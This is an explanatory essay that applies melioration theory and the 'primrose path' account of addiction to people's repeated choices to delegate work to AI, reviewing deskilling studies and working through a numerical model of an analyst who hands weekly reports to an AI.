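# The primrose path to complete AI delegation: a model of choosing the better option each time

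## Melioration and the original primrose path

Melioration is a theory of repeated choice which holds that people, like many animals, shift toward whichever option currently returns more and ignore how the shift affects later returns. Richard Herrnstein, a psychologist at Harvard, and Drazen Prelec of MIT used the theory to explain overwork, overspending and addiction, which people build up one small decision at a time and later regret. They called such a course a "primrose path", in which every step is the better option at the time but the end is worse than another the person could have reached.

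The same reasoning can apply to work that a person may either do or delegate to an AI system. Suppose an analyst writes a report every week. In one busy week she lets the AI write it, which takes her ten minutes and produces a report about as good as hers would have been. Delegating is again the better option the next week and in the weeks after that. Meanwhile, she becomes slower and less confident on the rare occasions when she writes a report unaided. Although delegating is the better choice each week, these choices together can leave her worse off than if she had kept writing some of the reports herself.

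### From matching to melioration

The theory grew out of experiments on animals. In the early 1960s Herrnstein proposed the matching law: the share of its responses that an animal gives to an option equals the share of its rewards that it gets from that option. With B1 and B2 for the responses to two options, and R1 and R2 for the rewards from them,

B1 / (B1 + B2) = R1 / (R1 + R2).

A pigeon that gets 30 grains from the left key and 10 from the right should therefore give the left key three pecks in four. The equation can also be written as R1/B1 = R2/B2, which means that both keys yield the same amount of grain per peck. If the pigeon pecks 300 times on the left and 100 times on the right, it gets one grain for every ten pecks from each key. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (2021) lists pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and humans among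 the species whose overall choices follow the law, though most studies find that animals favour the better option somewhat less than the law predicts.

The matching law describes where behaviour settles but not how it gets there. In 1980, Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed melioration as the process. If a peck on the left key currently yields more food than a peck on the right, the pigeon shifts pecks to the left. Where a timer releases the food, the extra pecks bring hardly any extra grain, so the return per peck on the left falls. The pigeon keeps shifting until the return per peck is the same on both keys, which is matching. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (2024) mentions several other strategies that could produce matching, some of them forms of reward maximization, and notes that matching is the best policy in some settings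 and a poor one in others. Only settings where matching is a poor policy can distinguish melioration from maximization.

Herrnstein (1990), in *Rational Choice Theory*, gives an example from tennis. A player facing an opponent at the net can lob or hit a passing shot. A lob wins the point nine times in ten when it is a complete surprise and one time in ten when the opponent fully expects it. A passing shot wins four times in ten as a surprise and three times in ten when expected. Almost everyone Herrnstein asked proposed using whichever shot was working better and switching when the other overtook it. A player who does this ends up lobbing about two thirds of the time, and either shot then wins about 37% of points. Lobbing about 40% of the time would win nearly 44%. But at that mix each lob is much more effective than each passing shot, so a player who goes by current results will start lobbing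 more often. Herrnstein's polling was informal, so it illustrates how natural the rule seems but is weak evidence of how people act.

### Four terms

The tennis player never makes a single, final choice. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, call such cases distributed choice, in which a person chooses repeatedly over some period and the outcome depends on the proportion of times they choose each option. Their examples include how often to exercise, how much to save and how hard to work as a freelancer. As Herrnstein argues, people become misers or gluttons through many minor choices, few of which deserve much blame, rather than through a decision on a particular day.

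In a distributed choice, an option's current return depends on the person's recent choices. The averaging window is the number of past choices that count, which Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) write as N in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*. One choice changes the recent proportions by a sixth for 6 rounds if N is 6, and by a twentieth for 20 rounds if N is 20. This window is easily confused with the period over which a person judges each option's current return. Melioration does not specify the length of that period, as *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) points out, so anyone who wants exact predictions has to supply it.

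An internality is an effect of a person's present choice on her own later returns that she ignores or underweights. The word is a variation on "externality", the economist's term for a harm or benefit to other people, such as the harm from factory smoke. Herrnstein and colleagues allow that a person might neglect the effect for several reasons. She may not know it exists, or may know but be unable to work out how it should affect her choices. She may also understand it but care too little, because the harm comes later and the benefit comes now.

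A matching point is a division of choices at which both options return the same, so melioration does not shift choices toward either one. The point is stable only if the option chosen more often after a small departure becomes the worse one, which corrects the departure. If that option becomes the better one, the departure grows. Melioration can also come to rest without equal returns, when one option has completely displaced the other. Apesteguia (2001), in *A Characterization of Melioration in Game Theoretic Frameworks*, counts this exclusive choice as matching too, since only one option is still in use. In practice, though, a person at a crossing of the value curves is indifferent between the options, whereas a person who now chooses only one option may still find it clearly better every time she compares them.

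### Caviar and hamburger

Herrnstein and colleagues illustrate the drawback of melioration with a person who lives on caviar and hamburger, both free. Her taste for hamburger stays the same however much of it she has eaten, but her taste for caviar fades quickly when she has had a lot of it recently. Prelec (1982) had earlier used an example with the same structure, a restaurant menu with a plain dish that stays equally appealing and an exotic dish best eaten rarely.

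Suppose a hamburger supper is always worth 4 and a caviar supper is worth 10 − 8c, where c is the share of recent suppers that were caviar. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from either paper.

| Share of caviar suppers (c) | Value of a caviar supper | Value of a hamburger supper | Average value per supper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.375 | 7 | 4 | 5.125 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
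| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A meliorator picks caviar whenever it would taste better tonight. She eats more and more of it until c reaches 0.75, the matching point, where caviar is worth as much as hamburger. Her average supper is then worth 4, the same as if she ate hamburger every night, so having caviar available has not improved her average. Whenever the second option has a constant value, a meliorator who reaches the matching point ends up with an average equal to that value.

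A maximizer stops at a caviar share of 0.375, while caviar is still worth 7 and hamburger 4, because another caviar supper would make later ones less valuable. Suppose the averaging window is 20 suppers. One more caviar supper raises the recent share by a twentieth for the next 20 suppers, which lowers the value of caviar by 0.4 throughout that time. At a share of 0.375 she will eat caviar at 7.5 of those 20 suppers, so she loses 7.5 times 0.4, or 3, which is exactly the amount by which caviar beats hamburger tonight. With a window of 6, the loss per caviar supper is larger, about 1.33, but it affects only 2.25 of them, so the total is again 3. A longer window spreads the internality over more suppers without reducing its total, a point Herrnstein and colleagues make in general terms.

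The 1993 paper uses an index, μ, for the weight a person gives to the internality, which runs from 0 for a pure meliorator to 1 for a full maximizer. In the supper example, the diner stops adding caviar when its lead over hamburger, 6 − 8c, has shrunk to 8μc, which gives c = 0.75 / (1 + μ). If she counts half of the internality, she eats caviar every second night and averages 5, so she recovers most of what the pure meliorator loses. How much a little foresight helps depends on the shape of the curves.

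### Overwork and the paradox of the bad habit

Eating too much caviar makes only caviar less enjoyable. The harm is wider in Herrnstein and colleagues' second example, the workaholic, who by their definition underweights what habitual extra hours do to the rest of life, such as relations with family and friends. As those relations suffer, an evening at home becomes less attractive, and working late becomes more attractive by comparison. Paradoxically, the more harm the habit has done, the more reason the person has each evening to continue it.

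Another illustrative example shows the effect of the harm. Let an evening at the office be worth 10 − 6w, where w is the share of recent evenings spent there, and let an evening at home always be worth 7. A meliorator settles at half of all evenings in the office and averages 7. If the late hours also damage home life, so that an evening at home is worth 7 − 2w, the matching point moves to three quarters of all evenings and the average falls to 5.5. If the damage is twice as great, so that an evening at home is worth 7 − 4w, the office is better at every share. The meliorator ends up there every evening, and each one is worth 4. The damage to home life turns a bad mixture into exclusive choice without making work any more rewarding.

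For their laboratory version, Herrnstein and colleagues drew similar curves, on which both payoffs fall as the share of "work" choices rises. The matching point was at about 20% "home" choices, and the best allocation was at about 86%.

### The primrose path account of addiction

Herrnstein and Prelec applied this structure to addiction in "A Theory of Addiction", a chapter in the 1992 volume *Choice Over Time*. Herrnstein had published a chart of the model two years earlier. In the model, the value of the addictive good falls steeply as the person uses more of it. The value of everything else also falls as use crowds it out. It recovers as the person returns to these alternatives, though at very high levels they too become less appealing.

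Melioration leads to heavy use, at a matching point where both curves on the chart are low. The best allocation is light, occasional use. Abstinence is worse than occasional use but better than the point where the meliorator ends up, so the meliorator would gain if somebody took the option away. Ordinary theories of rational choice have trouble accommodating this result. The best allocation is also hard to keep to, because the temptation to use more is strongest at low rates of use, where the addictive good seems far more rewarding than its competitors.

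Heyman (2013), in *Addiction*, builds a model that he describes as identical in form to Herrnstein and Prelec's, and it includes a case without a matching point. A host repeatedly offers a guest brandy. Each drink the guest accepts lowers the value of later drinks and, through trouble at home or at work, the value of whatever else he might do. Because both values fall together, a drink is worth more to him than no drink at every offer, and he accepts all 30 offers. If he instead compared whole sets of 30 decisions, using the same values, he would find that the set without a single drink was the best.

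In a second example of Heyman's, the curves do cross. A person who decides one choice at a time takes the drug on about 80% of occasions, while the best combination contains it on about 18%. Heyman adds that for most goods, deciding one choice at a time and choosing the best combination give similar results. The gap is large for goods that reduce the value of their competitors. In a third example, the drug does not reduce the value of a good alternative, the alternative gains value as the person turns to it, and drug use does not escalate.

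The 1992 chapter presents the primrose path alongside three other interpretations. According to *Four interpretations of addiction*, these treat addiction as a disease, as the choice of a rational self, and as the product of a divided self.

The theory does not require the traveller to be ignorant of where the path leads, although the name may suggest it. Herrnstein grants that addicts may know quite well how counterproductive their way of life is. Knowing where the path leads does not change the result of the next comparison if the person still decides by that comparison alone.

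### What carries over to AI

The same structure applies beyond drugs. Herrnstein and Prelec use it to predict more generally that people will invest too little in activities whose average return rises the more often they pursue them. Using a skill that needs regular practice to stay sharp is plausibly one such activity, and an AI system that can do the same task is an ever-present alternative.

The analyst's reports follow the primrose path only if two assumptions hold. The first is that returns depend on recent practice, so that a report she writes herself is worth less when she has written few lately. If the returns were fixed, taking the better option each week would also give the best total, as it does for someone repeatedly choosing between five dollars and ten. The second is that she decides by comparing current returns, with little or no weight on the effect on her later work. In experiments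 by Herrnstein and colleagues, paid volunteers came close to choosing this way under some conditions and were far from it under others.

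## What own work and delegated work are worth as practice falls

The analyst's weekly choice depends on the value of a report she writes herself and the value of one she hands to the AI. Both may change as she delegates more. The delegation share, p, is the fraction of reports in the averaging window that she handed to the AI. It runs from 0, when she has written all of them, to 1, when she has written none. If the window covers her last 20 reports and the AI wrote 5 of them, p is 0.25.

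Own-work value, v_S, is what writing the next report herself is worth, given the present delegation share. Delegated-work value, v_A, is what handing it to the AI is worth, given that same share. If she keeps the share up, her average value per report, V, is

V = (1 − p) × v_S + p × v_A.

Suppose that at a delegation share of 0.25 her own report is worth 8 and a delegated one 10. Her average is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 10, or 8.5. These values apply only at that share, because at 0.75 she would have had less practice and her own report might be worth only 6. At complete delegation, v_S drops out of the formula and V equals v_A. Her own work still has a value, which is what a report would be worth if she wrote one after months of writing none, but she cannot observe it until she writes one.

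Value covers everything that matters to the person choosing, including the quality of the result, the time and effort it takes, and any satisfaction in the work. A delegated report can therefore be worse than her own and still have a higher value because it took only ten minutes. v_A is the value of the report she ends up using, minus the time and effort of instructing the AI and checking what it wrote. Most of the studies below measure accuracy or completion, which are only parts of value.

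### Why own work may lose value

An analyst who has written no reports for two months has to look up steps she used to know, so she works more slowly. She makes mistakes she would once have caught. She has also lost context, because writing every report kept her familiar with the figures and the odd ways some departments record them. She is less sure of herself, so she may check everything twice or put the work off, and she may enjoy it less.

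Some effects could offset the fall in v_S. Someone who finds report-writing tedious may mind it less when she does it only once a month. She may also keep in practice through other work that uses the same skills. So whether and how far v_S falls as p rises depends on the kind of task.

*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. People acquire skills through practice and need practice to keep them. Basic abilities respond much less to practice. Training on a memory task, for example, mostly improves performance on that task. Cash and colleagues infer that these abilities may also withstand disuse, although they leave open what might happen if people handed work to AI for decades or from early childhood. If they are right, the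 analyst's report-writing would suffer but her general capacity to reason would not. Their inference from the effects of training to the effects of disuse still needs a direct test.

### Skills that never form

The clearest experimental evidence concerns people who use AI before they have learned to do the task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% gap. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

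The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all 26 people in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI did not. A developer who considered only task completion would have had some reason to prefer the assistant.

Because the developers were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, the lower scores can reasonably be attributed to it. The assistant kept their own-work value, which began low, from rising as far as it otherwise would have, but they did not lose a skill. The trial also does not compare no delegation with complete delegation, because only four developers in the AI group simply had the assistant write everything. These four were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood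 the code averaged 86%. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the differences may partly reflect who was more able or more curious to begin with.

A larger trial with school students found a similar drawback. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about a thousand high-school students and gave some of them a plain GPT-4 tutor for mathematics practice. These students did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Other students had a tutor that probed their knowledge instead of giving them answers. Cash and colleagues report that this second group did no worse on the exam than students who had never had AI.

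Field data are harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that cohorts of users practise differently, in a way consistent with AI-assisted practice. It does not attribute the difference to AI, and it relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial for causal evidence, so it adds little independent support.

At a high delegation share, v_S can be low either because a person has lost a skill or because she never acquired it. An analyst who used to write good reports can remember what her own work was worth, but a trainee who has delegated since her first week has no such memory and may assume that her work will always be worth as little as her first attempts.

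### Skills that people already have

Whether AI use erodes an existing skill is harder to establish. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested adults on fractions. In their first experiment, a randomly assigned group solved 12 problems with the help of GPT-5, which had the answers ready, then lost access to it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

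This comparison probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but a weak solver could reach that minimum with the AI's help. A second experiment, which analyzed data from 585 people, screened participants with a short test before the AI was available. The gap in solved problems shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

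Fifteen minutes is too short for anyone to forget fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people come to expect immediate answers and then give up more easily. The control group had also just had more practice. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, so they lost no money by giving up, whereas an analyst who abandons a report has to answer for it. Still, effort is part of own-work value, and the experiments are causal evidence that recent AI use can reduce what people achieve alone, at least for a few minutes. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers scored lowest, solving 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People had chosen how to use the AI, as in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

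*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, followed 67 people for longer. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged alone whether four news headlines with images were real or fabricated, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new ones alone. Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy on the headlines they discussed by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new headlines fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4, almost entirely because people missed more of the fabrications.

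The 15-point fall compares people's accuracy at the end of the first and last sessions, when they had just been using the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly presents it as a decline from before the study started. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI use that day, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so the data are compatible with both a substantial loss and no loss.

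Rani and colleagues attribute the steeper decline at least partly to dependence or tiredness that sets in right after using the chatbot. They had no group that worked without AI for the whole month, so they cannot rule out that repeated testing alone lowered accuracy. Thirty-eight of the 105 recruits also dropped out or failed attention checks, leaving 67. People might not notice a decline, since over the month 18 of the 67 grew more confident that the chatbot had taught them to spot fakes, although the group's scores did not improve.

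The best evidence on long-established professional skill comes from colonoscopy, where an AI system can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). That study covered 1,443 examinations performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the system and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The fall remained after statistical adjustment for other factors, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the season or the mix of patients could account for some of it.

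A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before and 36.3% afterwards. Neither change was statistically significant. The estimate for the experienced doctors is compatible with a modest decline, but hardly with one as large as the Polish estimate.

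Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients and not others, so their delegation share was between 0 and 1. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, and the experienced ones each performed between 47 and 260 examinations without it in the last phase, so their delegation share was returning to 0 during the measurements. If own-work value depends on recent practice, it should recover under those conditions, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the deskilling in Poland may have been temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI arrived, but that study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to have improved for other reasons.

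AI-assisted colonoscopy is a mild form of delegation, because the doctor still steers the instrument and watches the screen. The analyst who hands over a report gives up nearly all the practice of writing it, so her skill may fade more than a doctor's.

### Why delegated work may lose value as well

The analyst also uses her skill when the AI writes the report. She has to tell it what to cover and which figures to trust, notice when a total cannot be right, and answer her manager's questions afterwards. If she is out of practice, she may ask for the wrong thing or pass on an error. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (2025) divides the human contribution into defining the problem, judging the quality of the output and refining it. It argues on conceptual grounds that judging quality is the bottleneck, because someone who cannot tell a useful answer from a merely plausible one gains little from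 being good at writing prompts.

v_A would stay level if the AI rarely made mistakes, because a practised person would have few to catch. Automatic checks would also help, such as tests that a program has to pass or a check that a report's totals agree with the ledger. v_A could even rise with p, because a person who delegates often learns which instructions work and where the AI tends to go wrong. Cash and colleagues mention prompt-writing as a skill that people may develop in this way.

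An improvement in the AI itself raises v_A at every delegation share, which can hide a downward slope in v_A. If the analyst gets worse at checking while the AI gets better at writing, her delegated reports may improve every year and still be worse than if she had stayed in practice.

### Whether skilled users get more from AI

The largest data set on this question comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model used each transcript to rate the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and users at the intermediate level or above in 28% to 33%. When a session ran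 into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and everyone else 5% to 7%. Anthropic adjusted these comparisons for the type, subject and estimated value of the work, among other things.

Expertise here meant understanding the problem more than being able to write code. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a reconciliation script had to enforce. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other occupations. By analogy, the analyst could lose her fluency in drafting without lowering v_A much, as long as she still understood the figures. The Claude Code data do not show whether she can keep that understanding without writing reports.

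The difference between novices and intermediate users was much larger than the difference between intermediate users and experts. If a person who loses skill moves back along the same curve, v_A would stay almost level at first and drop only when she had lost most of her command of the subject. But Anthropic compared different people and didn't follow anyone as their skill declined. The two ratings also came from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user seem less expert.

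Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals at a large technology company who had 30 minutes to build a model with the same AI agent. The model had to predict which employees will leave, but the data did not record who had left. An agent that receives only the task description tends to invent the missing label from the variables it then uses as predictors. The resulting model appears to be at least 90% accurate, but the figure is meaningless because the reasoning is circular. Eleven of the 20 submissions had this flaw. Two experts realized their model was circular, and no novice did.

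Expertise made less difference to the finished work. Experts averaged 59% on validity and novices 50%, a small gap given how few people took part, and the novices' work was more complete. Three of the eight experts could answer none of the questions about what they had produced. The experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent. One of them gave the whole task to three subagents and ran out of time before he could review their work. Delegation can therefore lower the quality of the work even when users still have their skills, because they don't apply them.

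Participants who worked in a way that kept them informed also got less done before the half-hour deadline. Those who understood their work well completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for those who understood it poorly. An expert who understood everything completed only an eighth of the task, and remarked, "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it." Participants who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results, although graders did not rate those results higher. A person's own impression of v_A may therefore be too favourable.

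*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) has the advantage of random assignment. Employees of a large British firm planned and wrote articles for its website, and were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI tool. According to Fortune (2026), they included web analysts who regularly wrote such articles, marketing specialists who did related work, and data scientists and software developers. The AI narrowed the gap with the web analysts more for the marketing specialists than for the technical staff, and more in planning an article than in writing it. Prior knowledge thus seems to have mattered even with AI, but occupation was not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

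Shen and Tamkin, reviewing earlier research on call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing, note that less skilled workers tend to benefit most from AI. This need not contradict the previous finding, because the benefit is the difference between work with AI and work without it, and less skilled workers start from a lower level. For example, if AI raises a novice's work from 3 to 7 and an expert's from 8 to 9, the novice gains four times as much, but the expert's assisted work is still better. Larger gains for novices do mean that AI narrows the gap between them and experts, which suggests that a loss of skill would reduce v_A by less than it reduces v_S.

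### How much of either curve researchers have measured

To trace v_S and v_A as curves, researchers would have to keep comparable groups at several delegation shares, perhaps 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, until their skills settled, and then test everyone both with and without AI. These studies instead compare AI users with non-users, or the same people at different times. At best, they show whether own-work value falls, but not whether it falls steadily or only once a person has almost stopped practising. How much a mixed allocation can gain over complete delegation depends partly on which of these patterns holds.

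Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular tests with the AI switched off to measure how fast unaided performance changes, which is part of the necessary measurement. They have so far applied their measures only to a simulation. In its basic version, the human and the AI together never outperformed the better of the two alone, even when the human lost no skill. The pair did so only after Di Santi and Florida added a term that let the human's remaining skill improve the joint result. Adding this term builds in the assumption that v_A depends on skill, so the result is not evidence that it does.

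The evidence for a falling v_S is good for people who are still learning, since randomized trials with developers and with students both found it. The evidence is weaker for skills that people already have. The effects in Liu and colleagues' experiments appeared within minutes and may last only minutes, and the two colonoscopy studies disagree. A falling v_S is still a reasonable assumption for demanding tasks that people have delegated almost entirely, because skills generally depend heavily on practice.

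For v_A to fall, delegation has to weaken a skill, and the weaker skill has to make delegated work worse. Developers who used AI fell furthest behind in finding errors, and participants in the news study became worse at recognizing fabrications. People need skills like these to check an AI's work. The evidence that weaker skills make delegated work worse comes mostly from comparisons between experts and novices. Nobody has yet followed the same people through both steps, so it remains largely an assumption that v_A falls. The assumption is most plausible for tasks like the employee-attrition model, where the AI's mistakes look like good results. Where a machine can check the output, a constant v_A is the more natural starting assumption.

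## A worked example in which the AI is the better choice every time

Suppose that both the analyst's own reports and the delegated ones lose value in a straight line as her delegation share rises:

v_S = 60 − 20p

v_A = 100 − 50p

These numbers are illustrative, and no study has estimated them. When the analyst is in full practice, a report she writes herself is worth 60, after subtracting the value of the day she spends on it. The first report she hands over to the AI is worth 100, because it is about as good and takes her only ten minutes. After months without writing one, her own report would be worth only 40. A delegated report would by then have fallen from 100 to 50, because she has become worse at checking it.

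| Delegation share (p) | Own-work value (v_S) | Delegated-work value (v_A) | The AI's lead (v_A − v_S) | Average value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 53.3 | 83.3 | 30 | 63.3 |
| 2/3 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 |

Delegating is the better choice in every row. Yet an analyst who delegates everything averages 50, while one who never delegates averages 60. She does best by delegating one report in three, for an average of 63.3.

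In this example v_A falls two and a half times as steeply as v_S, but the evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts suggests that v_S falls more steeply. Which one falls faster does not change where the analyst ends up, because at complete delegation V equals v_A. If v_S fell by 60 instead of 20, the AI would still be the better choice at every share and she would still end with 50, although her best policy would then be to delegate nothing. Complete delegation is worse than never delegating only if v_A falls by more than 40, and there is little evidence that v_A falls at all. If v_A stayed at 100, her best policy would be to delegate everything.

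### Drawing the curves

A graph of the example has the delegation share on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and value on the vertical axis. Own-work value is a straight line falling from 60 at the left edge to 40 at the right. Delegated-work value is a steeper straight line above it, falling from 100 to 50. The lines get closer but would meet only at a share of 4/3, beyond the right edge, so there is no matching point.

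Average value follows a curve between the two lines. It starts at 60, the left end of the lower line, because an analyst who never delegates gets only her own work. It rises to 63.3 at a share of one third, returns to 60 at two thirds, and then falls to 50 at the right end of the upper line.

### From the first handover to the last

Suppose the averaging window covers 20 reports, one a week, and at the start the analyst has written all of them herself. Each report she delegates raises p by a twentieth, which lowers v_S by 1 and v_A by 2.5. In the first week she compares 60 with 100 and delegates. In the second week she compares 59 with 97.5 and delegates again. After ten delegated reports the values are 50 and 75, and after twenty they are 40 and 50. The AI's lead has shrunk from 40 to 10, but delegating has been the better choice every week. Her delegation share stops rising only because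 the window no longer contains any of her own reports.

Each of the first 16 delegated reports is also worth more than the 60 she used to get, and the seventeenth is worth exactly 60. Over the first 20 weeks she collects 1,525, compared with 1,200 if she had written everything herself. From then on she gets 10 less each week than if she had never delegated, so her total stays ahead for about a year.

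*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a similar process with an equation. In its model, the delegation share p changes at a rate of κ × p(1 − p) × (the AI's current advantage), where κ is the speed at which the person adjusts. With the analyst's numbers, the advantage is 40 − 30p, which is positive at every share, so once she has tried the AI, her share keeps rising towards 1. The size of the advantage affects only how fast her share approaches 1.

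Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts out less skilled than the AI will, after some finite time, perform worse than if she had never had it. In their main version, the AI's quality is constant, and the learner loses because with enough practice she would have overtaken it. The analyst here would never have overtaken the AI, since even in full practice her own report is worth 40 less than a delegated one. She loses instead because the delegated reports get worse. A person can therefore delegate too much even to an AI that is better than she has ever been.

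### Where another handover stops paying

The average value at any share follows from the two lines:

V = (1 − p)(60 − 20p) + p(100 − 50p) = 60 + 20p − 30p²

Its slope is 20 − 60p, which is zero at p = 1/3. Below that share a little more delegation raises the average, and above it a little more lowers the average. The slope can also be written as a difference between a gain and a loss:

slope of V = (v_A − v_S) − [(1 − p) × 20 + p × 50]

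The gain is the AI's lead on the next report. The expression in square brackets is the internality, the total loss that one more handover causes on later reports. Its first term is the loss on the fraction 1 − p of reports she will write herself, which lose value at a rate of 20. Its second term is the loss on the fraction p she will delegate, which lose value at a rate of 50. At the peak of V, the gain equals the internality.

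Suppose an analyst has delegated half of her last 20 reports and plans to continue at that rate. Delegating one extra report lowers the value of each report she writes over the next 20 weeks by 1, and of each one she delegates by 2.5. She will write 10 reports and delegate 10 in that time, so she loses 10 on the first group and 25 on the second, a total of 35. When she delegates half her reports, the AI's lead over her on a single report is only 25, so the extra delegation leaves her 10 worse off.

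As the share rises from 0 to 1, the AI's lead falls from 40 to 10 and the internality grows from 20 to 50. The internality grows because more of her later work is then of the kind that suffers most from her lack of practice. Both amounts are 30 at a share of one third. A delegated report is still worth 30 more than one of her own at that share, so to achieve the best mixture she must turn down a clearly better option two weeks out of three.

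To apply this condition, the analyst has to know how large the internality is. She can estimate the AI's lead from this week's work, but she can estimate the 20 and the 50 only after working at different delegation shares for long enough to see the difference.

### How much foresight is enough

The analyst may count only part of the internality. If μ is the weight she gives it, as in the supper example, she stops delegating more when

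v_A − v_S = μ × [(1 − p) × 20 + p × 50]

With the example's numbers this becomes 40 − 30p = μ(20 + 30p), and solving for p gives

p = (40 − 20μ) / (30(1 + μ))

If the formula gives more than 1, she delegates everything and p is 1.

| Weight on the internality (μ) | Delegation share she settles at | Average value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 54.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 62.7 |
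| 1 | 0.33 | 63.3 |

An analyst who counts a fifth of the internality or less will end up delegating every report, just as if she ignored it, even if she worries about getting out of practice. At complete delegation the internality is 50, all of it on delegated reports. A fifth of that is 10, which equals the AI's remaining lead. With any smaller weight, the lead is larger than the loss she counts.

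The diner who chose between caviar and hamburger was in a better position than the analyst. Her two options were equally good at the matching point, so a concern about later suppers, given any weight above zero, moved her some way towards the best allocation. The analyst's concern has to outweigh a lead of 10 before it changes anything.

If the analyst counts half of the internality, she hands two thirds of her work to the AI and averages 60. That is much better than 50, but a colleague who refuses to use the AI also averages 60. To get any lasting benefit from the AI, the analyst has to count more than half of the harm that each handover does to her later work.

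### Why a trial of her own work misleads her

After a year of complete delegation, the analyst might write a report herself to check whether delegating was a mistake. Her report is worth 40, while a delegated one would have been worth 50, so the trial seems to confirm that she was right to delegate.

Writing the report herself in fact left her better off, because that report stays in the averaging window for the next 20 weeks and raises the value of each report she delegates in that time from 50 to 52.5. She gave up 10 and gains 50, a net benefit of 40. But the benefit comes in small amounts, all on reports the AI wrote, so if she notices it at all, she may well conclude that the AI has improved.

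She would make a larger error if she used current returns to judge a lasting change. Apesteguia formalizes this way of judging as that of a meliorator, who values any other division of choices at the returns she gets under her present one. If she now delegates every report, writing two in three herself appears to be worth two thirds of 40 plus one third of 50, or 43.3, but it would be worth 63.3 once her practice had recovered. An analyst at the best mixture makes the opposite error when she sees that delegated reports are worth 83.3 and expects complete delegation to bring that every week, although she would end up with 50.

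The AI was ahead in every week of her records, so to see the decline she would have to compare the 50 she gets now with the 60 she got before she had the AI. That comparison is less reliable than a weekly one, because the reports may have become harder or her manager more demanding. LibreTexts' *Behavioral Economics* quotes Herrnstein and Prelec's remark that a person may be the last to see how far he has slipped, and may correct his course only when others prompt him.

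Telling people the truth may not be enough to change their choices. In one experiment, Herrnstein and colleagues told some participants that repeatedly choosing one option would speed up payments from both. Some who ignored this correct advice said their own results had made them doubt it. Each time they followed the advice, they waited longer for the next payment than if they had chosen the other option.

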